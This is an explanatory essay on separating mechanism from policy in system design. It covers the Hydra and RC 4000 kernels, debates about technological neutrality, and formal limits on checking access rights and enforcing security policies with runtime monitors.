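# Mechanism and policy: can neutral infrastructure make people safe?

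## What does it mean to separate mechanism from policy?

The separation of mechanism and policy is a design principle in computer science. A mechanism is the part of a system that makes actions possible or impossible, such as a name lookup, a signature check, or a check on whether a program may open a file. A policy is a set of rules for how people use the mechanism, such as who may open which file. Engineers who follow the principle build a mechanism that can support many policies and leave the choice among them to someone else. The idea took shape in operating systems around 1970. Designers have since applied it, knowingly or not, to the internet's naming system, web encryption, labels for online content, social media, and the connections between AI agents.

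In an office door with a card reader, the reader, the bolt and the cards are mechanism. The list of whose card opens the door, and at what hours, is policy. The manufacturer leaves that list to the tenant. This is a deferral, a designer's decision to leave a policy question to whoever builds on, runs or uses the mechanism. Before the tenant enters any names, the reader still has to respond to cards in some way, such as admitting all of them or none. That response is its default, the policy that applies when nobody chooses one. Because there is always a default, a deferral never leaves a system without a policy.

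Files on a shared computer work in much the same way. Whenever a program tries to open a file, the operating system checks the file's permissions and allows or refuses the request. This check is the mechanism, the owner's choice of who can read the file is the policy, and the permissions a new file gets when its owner sets none are the default. If the owner of the payroll file makes it readable by everyone, the whole company can read it even when the check works perfectly.

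A protocol is a published set of rules that lets independently built programs communicate. Email passes between rival companies because their servers follow the same protocol. Infrastructure means shared technical building blocks that many independent parties depend on. A tenant can change a lock they dislike, but a company can do very little alone to change how the world's email servers exchange messages. So when the designers of infrastructure settle a policy question, or leave it open, they do so for a great many people.

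### The RC 4000 and its nucleus

An operating system is the software that shares one computer among many programs. Its innermost part, the kernel, controls the hardware directly, and every other program must go through it for memory, processor time or access to a disk. An error in the kernel can crash the whole machine, and any rule in the kernel applies to everyone who uses the machine.

*The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System* (Brinch Hansen, 1970) describes such a kernel for the RC 4000, a computer from the Danish firm Regnecentralen. Brinch Hansen complained that most operating systems assumed a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches or answering people at terminals. A customer who needed another way found the system hopeless to modify. Replacing it was hardly easier, because the rest of the software depended on its conventions.

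His nucleus had "no built-in strategy", by which he meant what later writers called policy. Running programs, or processes, formed a family tree. A parent process could create a child, give it part of the parent's own memory, start it, stop it and remove it. Programmers could build their own schemes out of these operations. For example, if two children had to share one area of memory, the parent could stop the first, copy it out to disk, copy the second in and start that one. The nucleus supplied each step, but whoever wrote the parent decided when to swap and which child should go first. Several operating systems could therefore run on one machine at the same time, each as an ordinary program.

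Some rules did stay in the nucleus. A process could give out only resources it already had and could control only its own descendants, which kept processes from harming one another. Brinch Hansen also briefly mentions that active processes took equal turns on the processor, wherever they were in the tree. That rule determines how to divide a scarce resource, so it is hard to see as anything but a policy.

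### Hydra

The fullest early trial of the principle was Hydra, the kernel of C.mmp, an experimental machine that a team at Carnegie Mellon University built from up to 16 minicomputers with a shared memory. In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) credited Brinch Hansen with the argument for separating mechanisms from policies and made that separation one of their design principles. Henry Levy's textbook chapter *The Hydra System* explains that Hydra was a base for building operating systems rather than a complete one. Users could write their own file systems, command languages and schedulers as ordinary programs, where a mistake would not crash the machine.

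Hydra's designers separated mechanism from policy for flexibility. Wulf and colleagues wrote that separation leaves complex decisions "in the hands of the person who should make them", by which they meant the higher-level system designer. In *Overview of the Hydra Operating System Development*, Wulf, Levin and Pierson (1975) more modestly described Hydra's philosophy as essentially an admission that its designers could not anticipate all the ways people might use it. This is a good argument for leaving a choice open, but it does not ensure that the next person will choose well.

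### How Hydra shared out its processors

A computer usually has more programs ready to run than processors to run them on, so it needs a rule for which program runs next and for how long. The Hydra team wanted users to write that rule. *HYDRA/C.mmp* (Wulf, Levin and Harbison, 1981), a retrospective by three of the project's designers, describes why this was difficult. A user-written scheduler may be buggy or even malicious, so it cannot control the hardware directly. It has to run in its own protected compartment, and switching into that compartment is slow. Scheduling choices come up every few milliseconds, so switching for each one would have taken far too much time.

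The team therefore split the job by time scale. The kernel handled the choices that arise within milliseconds. User-written programs, the Policy Modules, handled those that arise over a large fraction of a second or more. One round went like this:

1. A Policy Module creates a process and attaches a mailbox to it, through which the kernel will report on that process.
2. The module sets the terms: the priority of the process, the length of each turn on a processor, the number of turns, a ceiling on memory, and how long the process may sit waiting for something before the kernel hands it back.
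3. The module asks the kernel to start the process. The kernel confirms that the process fits into memory and that the machine has a suitable processor.
4. The kernel runs the process alongside those of other Policy Modules. Higher priority goes first, and equals take turns.
5. When the process has used up its turns, waited too long or asked for too much memory, the kernel stops it and puts a message in the mailbox. The message gives the reason, the resources that the process consumed and the load on the whole machine.
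6. The module reads the message and chooses what to do: grant another allotment, change the terms, or run something else.

In the book's example, a module hands the kernel a group of processes with equal priority and gives each one thirty turns of one second. The kernel then needs no further instruction about a process until its thirty seconds are up. A module that served people at terminals might set much shorter turns so that everyone made steady progress, while one that served long calculations might set longer turns because each switch between processes wastes a little time. Both modules could run at once, using the same kernel code.

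A process could also ask the kernel for a guaranteed interval without interruption, for example when it was about to change data that other processes shared. If the time its module had allotted covered the interval, the kernel granted the request and would refuse any attempt by the module to stop the process early. If not, the kernel returned the process to the module, which could grant more time, restart the process with its request denied, or leave it stopped.

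The kernel still contained some policy. "Highest priority first, then equal turns" is a scheduling policy with adjustable settings, which Wulf, Levin and Harbison call a parametrized policy. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (Levin et al., 1975) described the kernel as "(almost) entirely" mechanisms. The kernel made policy decisions only to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness required. If two Policy Modules each request every processor, the kernel has to settle the conflict because it is the only software with authority over both. But someone still has to decide what counts as fair. A module with many processes will do much better if each process gets an equal share than if each module does.

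Hydra's handling of memory fits Levin's description less well, because the kernel seems to have done more than arbitrate. Hydra moved pages, which are fixed-size blocks of memory, between main memory and disk. According to the 1981 book, the kernel itself chose which idle pages to remove from main memory, and Policy Modules had only limited control over that choice.

### Protection and security

The Hydra team separated mechanism from policy in security, as it did in scheduling. A program could use a file, or any other object, only through a capability, an unforgeable reference that lists the permitted operations. Wulf and colleagues wrote that "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy." Protection meant the check on each operation. Security depended on the rules under which people used that check (passwords were their example of a policy matter) and on the reliability of the programs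 that handled the protected objects. They aimed to supply the means for building a highly secure system, and "not to inherently provide that security".

Cohen and Jefferson (1975), in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, give a case in which the distinction matters. The creator of a file may want to be able to withdraw someone's permission to read it later, while a reader who relies on the file may want a promise that this will never happen. Both wishes are reasonable, but no system can grant both for the same file. Hydra's designers did not choose between them. They planned one mechanism that permits revocation and another, freezing, that prevents it. Users could also build more elaborate arrangements from the parts provided, such as binding arbitration by a procedure that both sides trust. Wulf and colleagues left out a built-in notion of ownership for a similar reason. Ownership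 suits some security schemes, but building it into the lowest level of the system would have ruled out others.

So a Hydra system with foolish rules could be insecure even if every check in the kernel worked as its designers intended. The designers acknowledged this. Their sentence describes a division of labour, and the security half still had to be done.

### What the designers thought afterwards

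Accounts of the result differ in tone. Mashburn, in *The C.mmp/Hydra Project*, lists the separation of policy and mechanism among the project's criteria and reports that the finished system, which had served the department since mid-1975, met its goals. Wulf, Levin and Harbison agree that the system worked. Several file systems, command languages and schedulers coexisted on it, and a failure in a Policy Module could not bring down the kernel. They are much more critical of the separation itself, which still seemed to them a good concept but had too much overhead in Hydra. They continued to believe that an efficient separation was possible in principle, but conceded that they had not achieved it.

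The problems arose at the boundary between the kernel and the modules. Handing a process back to its module and restarting it took a long time, and a module might receive notice that a process had resumed before notice that it had paused. The three authors disagreed about the cause. Some thought the kernel should have had more discretion over memory, with the modules only advising it. Others thought the modules had too little control and were slow because they had to second-guess the kernel. Mashburn's verdict and theirs are compatible if "met its goals" means that users could write their own policies. Whether those policies ran fast enough to be practical is a separate question, and on that the book deserves more weight, because its authors were criticizing a boundary they had designed and had every reason to defend.

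Two of the open questions in security also came up again. Objects in Hydra had no owner, so the team could not work out whom to charge for storing them. Cohen and Jefferson had used revocation to illustrate the freedom that Hydra offered, but six years later the 1981 book listed it among the problems that the project did not address. Users gain little from a choice of policies if the mechanism that one of those policies needs is left unfinished.

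The book also says that no user must put up with unsuitable facilities "if he has the energy and gumption" to define better ones. The basic protection facilities were expected to be enough for a typical user. That arrangement was perhaps reasonable on a research machine used by computer scientists. Elsewhere, most people will never write a policy and will live under the default or under rules somebody else has written.

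### Later uses

Most widely used operating systems have kept their schedulers in the kernel, but the Hydra arrangement has returned. In 2021 Jack Humphries and colleagues, at Google and Stanford, described ghOSt, which moves scheduling decisions for Linux into ordinary programs outside the kernel. The kernel sends these programs messages about which tasks are ready, and they reply by assigning tasks to processors. Sequence numbers let the kernel reject decisions based on stale information. If the outside program crashes, its tasks fall back to the standard Linux scheduler. In 2024 Linux gained a facility with a similar purpose, sched_ext, which lets administrators load their own scheduling rules into a running kernel.

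A related idea comes from network design. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark asked where in a network a function such as error checking belongs. Their main example is a file sent from one computer's disk to another's. Even if the network checks every packet, the file may still arrive damaged, because a disk misread it or a computer's memory corrupted it before it reached the network. The network's checks can save time, but only a comparison of the finished copy with the original catches every such fault, and the programs at the two ends have to make that comparison. Saltzer, Reed and Clark applied the same reasoning to encryption. If the network does the encrypting, users have to trust it with the keys, and the message is exposed between the network and the application.

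Wulf and colleagues left decisions in Hydra to higher-level designers because those designers would want different things, whereas Saltzer, Reed and Clark left functions to the ends because the system between them could not complete those functions. Both arguments favour a simple, general core, with much of the important work done outside it. In the file transfer example, however, sender and receiver both want the copy to be correct. When the sender is a fraudster, a check at the ends protects the receiver only if the receiver's own software performs it, and somebody has to decide what that software should accept.

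Hydra served one university department, and its designers could say who would make the decisions they had left open. For infrastructure that billions of people use, the role of higher-level designer is split among browser makers, registries, network operators, companies, governments and users, and each can say that someone else should have written the rule. If security is a policy, it is unclear who is responsible for it.

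## Can a technical building block be neutral?

Hydra's designers left security policy to other people. That seems fair if the mechanism favours nobody, since whoever writes the policy can answer for the results. Engineers use the word "neutral" in at least three senses. A building block is neutral in purpose if it favours no particular use, as when a network carries email and video alike. It is neutral in treatment if the same rules apply to every user, and neutral in effect if nobody gains or loses power because of it. Designers often achieve neutrality of purpose and treatment, then speak as if neutrality of effect followed.

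### A tunnel past the provider

*Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002), a paper on internet design, gives an example that separates the three. Some broadband companies at the time barred home customers from running a server, a program that answers requests from other computers, unless they paid a higher business rate. A provider could look for servers by checking port numbers, labels on packets that usually reveal the application. But customers could get round the ban with a tunnel, software that wraps packets inside other packets so that the provider cannot see what they are for.

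The tunnel is neutral in purpose, because it carries any application, and neutral in treatment, because it works the same way for everyone who installs it. But it shifts power from the provider to the customer, who can avoid the higher price. Clark and colleagues do not assume that the customer should win. They write that charging people according to what they will pay is not a moral wrong, and that airlines did much the same by reserving cheap fares for travellers who stayed over a Saturday night. An engineer who sees the customer as the underdog will build the tunnel, and so take the customer's side in the dispute.

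Leaving the tunnel unbuilt would not be neutral either, since the provider would keep its power to inspect and to charge. The tunnel takes something away from the provider if the baseline is the contract, but it only restores what the provider took from the customer if the baseline is a network on which nobody inspects packets. Engineering alone probably cannot settle which baseline is right.

### Winner's bridges and tomatoes

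The general case against neutrality is older than the web. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, argued that technical things can have political qualities of their own. One strand of his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A design makes some actions easier and others harder or impossible.
2. The difficulty often falls on one group more than on another.
3. An arrangement that settles who can do what is political, whether a legislature makes it or an engineer does.
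4. So a design can be political in itself, apart from what anyone later intends by using it.

His best-known example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Winner held that the planner Robert Moses built them low to block buses, and so keep the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses from reaching the beaches. Other scholars dispute this history, and Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, accepts it only for the sake of argument. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, points out that even an imaginary bridge would refute the claim that technology can never carry values. That is logically fair, but an imaginary bridge is not evidence of how often real designs have such effects.

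Winner's other example, the mechanical tomato harvester, is more useful here because it does not depend on anyone's motives. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which suited only large farms because it cost more than $50,000. Winner reports that the number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and he attributes the loss of some 32,000 jobs to mechanization. Other changes in farming may have contributed. The harvester worked equally well for any grower who could afford it, and small growers could lose out without anyone wishing them harm. People who design infrastructure cause harm this way much more often than they do deliberately, as Winner claimed Moses did.

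### Designing for conflict

Clark and colleagues, writing as engineers, reached a similar conclusion: "There is no such thing as value-neutral design." They observe that the internet's early builders shared a goal, but its present users do not. Music fans want to exchange recordings and rights holders want to stop them, while governments want to tap conversations that people want to keep private. They call this continuing contest "tussle". They argue that a mechanism limits which policies anyone can choose, so if two parties want opposed policies and the mechanism supports only one, the designer has decided between them, perhaps without noticing.

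This directly challenges the principle behind Hydra, and they cite the Hydra team's 1975 paper as an early statement of that principle. Hydra's unfinished revocation, for example, favoured a file's readers over its creator, although nobody had decided to favour them.

However, their slogan is stronger than their argument. Elsewhere in the paper they call value-neutral design "at best, extremely difficult" and ask researchers to look for parts of mechanisms that really are neutral. They still want engineers to try to separate mechanism from policy, because doing so can keep some parts of a system out of disputes. Their argument is strongest where interests conflict and much weaker where they coincide, as with a check for damaged files that both sender and receiver want. So Berjon's flat claim in *The Web Has Values* that no technology is morally neutral goes further than this reasoning supports.

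The internet's own institutions do not claim that its effects are neutral. *IETF Mission Statement* (Alvestrand, 2004) says that neither the internet nor the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's protocols, is value-neutral. APNIC's *RFC 8890* (2020), an article from the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, gives an example. People can publish online without a licence or a disclosed identity, and the network's design makes it hard for a government to impose either requirement, which favours dissidents over censors.

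If engineers cannot avoid influencing these conflicts, Clark and colleagues want them to design with the conflicts in mind. Their main principle is to design for variation in outcome, so that people in different places can settle a dispute differently without breaking the system. When a design dictates one result, people who dislike that result will work around the design, as users do when they tunnel through a company firewall.

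"Tussle in Cyberspace" also advises engineers to separate functions that are likely to be disputed separately, even if the design is less efficient. It cites domain names as a failure to do this, because they identify both machines and brands. The marker in a packet that requests faster delivery is a successful example. Designers could have let the network infer priority from the port number instead. Providers might then have pressed customers to leave traffic unencrypted to keep the port number visible, and customers would have disguised one application as another to get better service. With a separate marker, people can argue about speed without also arguing about encryption.

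The remaining principle is to design for choice. Email users can pick their own mail server, for instance one with a good spam filter. Clark and colleagues admit that choice is a burden for inexperienced users, and expect other companies to rate services or sell software with the choices already made. Those companies then set the default for everyone who relies on them. Having a choice can also be of little use. Fast delivery never became an open service across the internet. Customers could mark packets for it, but they couldn't route those packets through providers that honoured the mark, and providers had little prospect of being paid.

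Even a design that follows all this advice will favour someone. Clark and colleagues concede that giving users more choice can look like a bias against providers, but they defend it because choice drives competition. Technology also can't always protect the choice it offers. Users can encrypt their traffic to stop a provider from interfering, but a government with a monopoly provider can refuse to carry encrypted traffic. Clark and colleagues still see a benefit, because the government then has to make its policy public.

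In a later talk, *Human rights in the balance*, Clark described designers as people who build a playing field and can tilt it. He recalled that the IETF declined in 2000 to write standards for wiretapping under a US law. 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile networks, does write interception standards. The IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of its own standards but left the details to others. Clark described the general choice as designing the playing field or letting the game take place somewhere else.

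### Do values lie only in use?

Many engineers, and a few philosophers, hold that people's uses of a thing can be good or bad but the thing itself cannot. A knife can be used to kill someone or to peel an orange. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view. As Miller reconstructs his argument, if artifacts contained values in any interesting sense, we could find those values by examining the artifacts. But a drawing of one of Robert Moses's overpasses contains only numbers, and nothing in it marks the clearance as racist but not the depth of the roadbed. Pitt concludes that artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in the trivial sense that people made decisions about them and all decisions involve values. He also worries that people who blame machines are excusing themselves. Miller replies that arms dealers excuse themselves by calling their weapons neutral tools.

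Purpose-built objects are hard for Pitt to explain. Miller discusses the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers for speed and no way to keep different people's ashes separate. Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces clearly meet this test. City benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down, may not, because an armrest can also help an elderly person stand.

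Heyndels thinks several of Miller's replies fail but agrees that Pitt is wrong. Pitt looks for values among weights and measurements, yet a proper description of a hammer or a furnace must say what it is for. Investigators can discover an artifact's function from its history and its role in a larger system, much as biologists discover what a heart does. Artifacts can also have functions their makers never intended, some of them harmful.

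So the claim that values never lie in artifacts seems false, but Miller's test settles little about infrastructure. A tunnel can hide a forbidden server, and it can also protect a traveller's bank details on a hotel network. Because the tunnel has this other justification, the test is inconclusive, and Pitt could be nearly right about tunnels even if he is wrong about furnaces. The test will be inconclusive for most general mechanisms, since being general means having many justifications.

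That would still not make the tunnel neutral in effect. The philosopher David Morrow, whose argument appears in an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), holds that technologies are not always neutral because they change how easy or hard people's options are. His argument does not depend on machines having values. The person who chooses a harmful act remains responsible for it, but the designer can also be responsible for making it easy.

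### Credible neutrality

In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), Vitalik Buterin proposes a more modest standard. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum (a ledger that many computers maintain together), uses "mechanism" as economists do, to include incentives, so his term covers rules that Hydra's designers would have called policy.

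Buterin gives four rules for making a building block neutral: write no specific people or outcomes into it, let the public check the rules and their execution, keep it simple, and do not change it often. Simplicity matters because a designer can easily hide a favour in a system with fifty interacting settings. Frequent changes are a problem because anyone who revises the rules knows who currently stands to gain. A system that follows all four rules treats people neutrally and lets the public see that it does. This evidence is valuable because people who distrust one another will keep using a shared system only if each can see that nobody has rigged it.

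Ethereum at the time paid two units of its currency to anyone who mined a block, which meant winning a computing race to add the next batch of transactions. Buterin contrasts this with awarding 1,000 coins to Bob because he writes good code. The mining rule names nobody, but Buterin concedes that it favours people with access to hardware and cheap electricity. It also pays developers nothing, which treats them all equally but which he considers a poor way to get software written. He therefore wants a mechanism to solve the problem it is meant for, and accepts less neutral arrangements, such as temporary payments to developers, where nobody has found a better option.

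Another rule he calls credibly neutral, which removes any post that five people flag, is a harder case for safety. Five people acting together could silence anyone, and a person with many enemies would lose posts that a popular person would keep. In both mining and flagging, everyone faces the same rule, but the advantage goes to whoever can most easily supply computation or flags. A moderator could perhaps recognize five flags as a harassment campaign, but credible neutrality discourages that kind of discretionary judgement.

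### What network architects mean by "neutral"

Shilton (2018), in *Engaging Values Despite Neutrality*, studied how engineers on the Named Data Networking (NDN) project use the word "neutral" in their work. The project spans ten campuses and aims to redesign the internet's basic protocols. A computer on an NDN network asks for data by name and can accept it from any machine that has a copy. The US National Science Foundation provided more than $13.5 million over seven years and encouraged the team to think about social consequences.

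Shilton joined in 2011 with funding to raise such questions, and a council of outside experts talked with the team twice a year. Over three years she attended meetings and interviewed nine lead researchers, two graduate students and two staff members. Her observations produced about 50 hours of field notes and transcripts. She and a student then sorted the material by topic to see which kinds of work led engineers to discuss values.

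Team members often said that NDN could serve good or bad ends equally. Yet the same people argued heatedly about how well it would resist government surveillance. Shilton came to think that "neutral" was at least partly their word for interoperability. They wanted the core of the network to work with any application, and so to contain as little as possible. This neutrality of purpose is a reasonable engineering goal, but it made other values hard to discuss because the engineers tended to treat social questions as somebody else's job. "This is not an NDN problem; it's an applications problem," one lead researcher told a meeting.

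They held this view because nobody could say who would use NDN or what businesses would build on it. One lead researcher also argued that regulation and business models affect privacy more than architecture does. Hypothetical scenarios, such as how NDN might help a government to wiretap, rarely changed anyone's mind, but working software was more persuasive. When the team needed webcams to test a video application, a staff member realized that the one in his office would publish pictures of high-school interns over a network that copies data from machine to machine. Regulators might restrict what people do with those copies, but the architecture creates them. Similarly, a researcher working on traffic data for cars began to think about fairness when he had to decide which data to send first over a slow connection.

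Shilton studied only one team and was there to provoke the discussions she recorded, so we can't tell from the study how common these attitudes are. She also warns that engineers who test their own software will mostly discover the concerns of people like themselves. The NDN team's examples included reading *The New York Times* and driving to work in heavy traffic.

The engineers found it hardest to avoid questions of value when they worked on trust. NDN programs verify where data came from by checking a digital signature. Every program can run the same check, but it needs the right cryptographic key for the right person, and somebody has to decide how it gets one. A staff member said even a basic arrangement for the project's small test network took two months to get working. A senior adviser to the foundation offered to get the team a sign reading "magic happens here" when it discussed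 its plans for checking content with outside evaluators.

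## What can a mechanism guarantee under every policy?

The signature check in Named Data Networking gives users some assurance whichever keys they decide to trust, but everything else depends on that decision. This reference uses its own working definition to separate what a mechanism guarantees from what it leaves to policy. Let M be a mechanism, P(M) the set of policies people can choose when using M, and φ a property, such as "no stranger can read this file".

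- φ is embedded in M if it holds under every policy in P(M).
- φ is open in M if it holds under some policies in P(M) and fails under others.
- φ is ruled out by M if it holds under no policy in P(M).

The definition assumes that M works as its designers intended. A bug can break an embedded property, but a choice of policy cannot.

Hydra had properties of both the embedded and the open kind. Only the kernel could create or alter a capability, so no program could forge one, whatever rules users adopted. Hydra left open who received a capability. In an example from Cohen and Jefferson, a user who can read and write a file removes the right to write from a copy of the capability and puts that copy in a shared object. A second user picks it up and passes it to a third in the same way. The third user's capability is genuine, but the kernel does not check whether that person ought to read the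 file.

A mechanism can rule out a property under every policy. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an early version of Unix in which the owner of a file could set permissions for himself and for all other users as a group, so no setting let him share a file with one colleague and keep it from another.

By definition, adding policies to P(M) without changing anything else can make an embedded property open, but it can never make an open property embedded. Suppose the maker of an office card reader adds a setting that leaves the door unlocked all day. Tenants gain a useful choice, but the guarantee that nobody gets in without a card, which used to hold for every tenant, now depends on the setting. Removing policies can make an open property embedded, as when the designers of TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, removed weak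 options.

### Can a right leak?

A designer can prove an embedded property once, for everybody, but someone has to check an open property for each policy, which can be hard. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) give the example of finding out whether a user named O'Hara could ever get access to file X. You have to check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have it, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

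Harrison and colleagues put this kind of question into mathematical form using an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects can change the matrix only through a fixed set of commands. A command may first test whether certain rights are present. It then carries out basic operations that add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object.

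Suppose Sam owns a file called Data and Joe has no rights to it. The system has a single command for granting access, which adds "read" to the receiver's cell for a file if the giver owns that file. Sam uses the command to let Joe read Data.

| User | Rights over Data before | Rights over Data after |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | none | read |

Before he does this, Sam may want to know whether Joe could pass the right on to someone else. Sam could do so himself, so Harrison and colleagues would take him and any other trusted user out of the matrix, then ask whether any sequence of commands could put "read" into a cell that lacked it. They call this a leak, and they call the starting matrix safe for that right if no sequence produces one. Sam's matrix is safe because nobody left in it owns Data, so the command's test always fails, even if a third user, Ann, joins. But if the command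 tested for "read" instead of "own", Joe could give the right to Ann, and Ann could give it to anyone else.

Real systems have many commands, which can combine in unexpected ways. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every protection system and starting matrix, whether a given right can leak.

Their proof relies on an older result about Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states. Its state and the symbol under the head together determine its next move. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine:

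1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's state becomes another right, which the subject under the head has over itself.
4. Each rule of the machine becomes a command. Take the rule "in state q, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The command checks that a subject has the rights q and X over itself, replaces them with Y, and gives p to the subject on its left.
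5. If the head moves past the last cell in use, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine step by step. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always tell whether a right leaks could therefore tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

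In this model, the mechanism checks each access against the matrix, and the commands and the starting matrix act as the policy. Every access obeys the matrix under every policy, so this is an embedded property. The mechanism leaves open whether a stranger's name will ever appear in the matrix, and because the mechanism is so general, no tool can answer that question for every policy.

### Which systems can people check?

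The theorem does not make any particular system unsafe, and individual systems can still be easy to analyse, as both versions of Sam's command were. Harrison and colleagues did not want to discourage people from trying to verify operating systems, but thought that such work would have to focus on restricted or individual cases. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of new subjects. A real computer has finite storage, so the question is decidable in principle, although the general problem probably still takes exponential time.

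They could solve one restricted case, in which each command performs a single operation. Such a command cannot both create a file and give someone rights over it, so an attacker gains little by creating many files. They calculated that the shortest route to a leak takes at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of subjects and o the number of objects, including the subjects. For Sam, Joe and Data, with the rights "own" and "read", the limit is 2 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 25, so a program could check for leaks by trying every sequence of up to 25 commands.

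The original analysis of these systems wrongly assumed that deletions never matter. Tripunitara and Li found the mistake and corrected the proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Sam's system has no deletions, so its limit still holds. But few real systems are so simple. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, and Harrison and colleagues conceded that their solvable class was not very realistic.

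The take-grant model, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, is more useful. In this model, a user with a "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a user with a "grant" right over another can give that user any of his own. An analyst can check whether a right can spread by looking for suitable chains of these rights between users. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in Matt Bishop's textbook on computer security, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

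Designers can't always tell in advance which restriction will help. Detecting leaks is undecidable even when nobody can ever remove a right and the matrix can only fill up, according to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. So generality does make safety harder to assure, but how much harder depends on which kind of generality the designer wants. Hydra's designers hoped to support every useful policy, and an ambition that broad makes automatic checking much harder.

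### What can a monitor enforce?

Some mechanisms cannot enforce certain rules at all. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied mechanisms that monitor a running program and stop it if it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access checks work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. It has no information about what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data.

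Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. A safety property forbids some bad event. Any run that violates it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor stops the program at its next attempt to send a message.

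Ordinary access rules are safety properties, but several other things people want from a secure system are not. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on whether the output would have been different if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. If the rule is that nobody should wait forever for a printer, the monitor can never detect a violation, because someone who is still waiting might yet get the printer. A ten-second limit would make violations detectable, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because stopping a program doesn't keep the ten seconds from passing.

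Schneider also considers an online sale. After a customer pays, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the program deliver. The seller can therefore take the money and do nothing without breaking any rule that the monitor can enforce.

There are partial ways around these limits. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the one people want. For example, a ban on all messages after a file has been read will prevent leaks through messages, but it will also block harmless ones. Engineers can also analyse a program before it runs. Later researchers showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce more policies than those that only halt a program. In every case, the monitor has to recognize all the relevant actions. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hidden deep inside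 it.

Both technical meanings of "safe" differ from the everyday one. For Harrison and colleagues, a system is safe if a particular right cannot spread, but someone who already has that right may still abuse it. For Schneider, a safety property holds if a particular event never happens. A program that stops before doing anything violates no safety property, but if it controls a hospital ventilator, the patient may die. Schneider still saw a use for monitors in such equipment, because most of its requirements are that something must never happen.

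### Defaults and missing mechanisms

If a mechanism leaves a property to policy, people who never choose a policy depend on the default. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse access unless a rule permits it, a principle called fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that people are more likely to notice when access is wrongly refused than when it is wrongly allowed. A new employee left off a list of permitted users can't get in and complains, but a dismissed employee left off a list of banned users can still get in, and perhaps nobody notices. The principle assumes that wrongly refusing access does less harm than wrongly allowing it, which may not be true when a doctor needs a patient's record in an emergency.

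Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They warned that focusing narrowly on mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could give people false confidence in the whole system.

A sound mechanism may also depend on an unsound one. In *The Inevitability of Failure*, Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues (1998) argued that software makers were trying to build security into applications that ordinary operating systems could not protect. A malicious program might tamper with such an application, bypass it or impersonate it. They imagined a flawless hardware encryption device with the keys already safely inside. Another program on the same computer could still impersonate the device, or wait until the user had activated the device and then use the keys itself. Similarly, SSL, the predecessor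 of TLS, protected data as it crossed the network, but not from an attacker who had broken into the computer at either end.

In their view, the missing mechanisms included mandatory controls, which are rules that only an administrator can change, so a careless user or a hostile program cannot loosen them. They also included a trusted path, which assures users that they are dealing with genuine software. Windows NT had a trusted path for logging in but did not extend it to other applications. Without such a path, a program downloaded from the web could imitate a password box perfectly and collect whatever people typed.

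The end-to-end argument relies on the computers at the ends of a network, but Loscocco and colleagues show that applications on those computers cannot guarantee anything that the operating system lets other programs undo. They worked at the US National Security Agency, which was developing operating systems of the kind they recommended. They describe possible attacks rather than counting actual ones, but one possible attack is enough to refute a guarantee. They also admit that a secure operating system would not be sufficient. For example, an online shop that needs a digital signature on every transaction may do better to handle signatures in the application.

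### Is safety a property of components?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, would object to looking for safety in a mechanism at all. In *Safety-III*, she defines safety as freedom from losses that the people with a stake in a system consider unacceptable. She argues that safety depends on context, while reliability does not. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe. In a crowded mall, the same gun would be just as reliable but not safe. *System safety engineering* (2014), an article on her work, quotes her conclusion that safety "must be controlled at the system level, not the component level".

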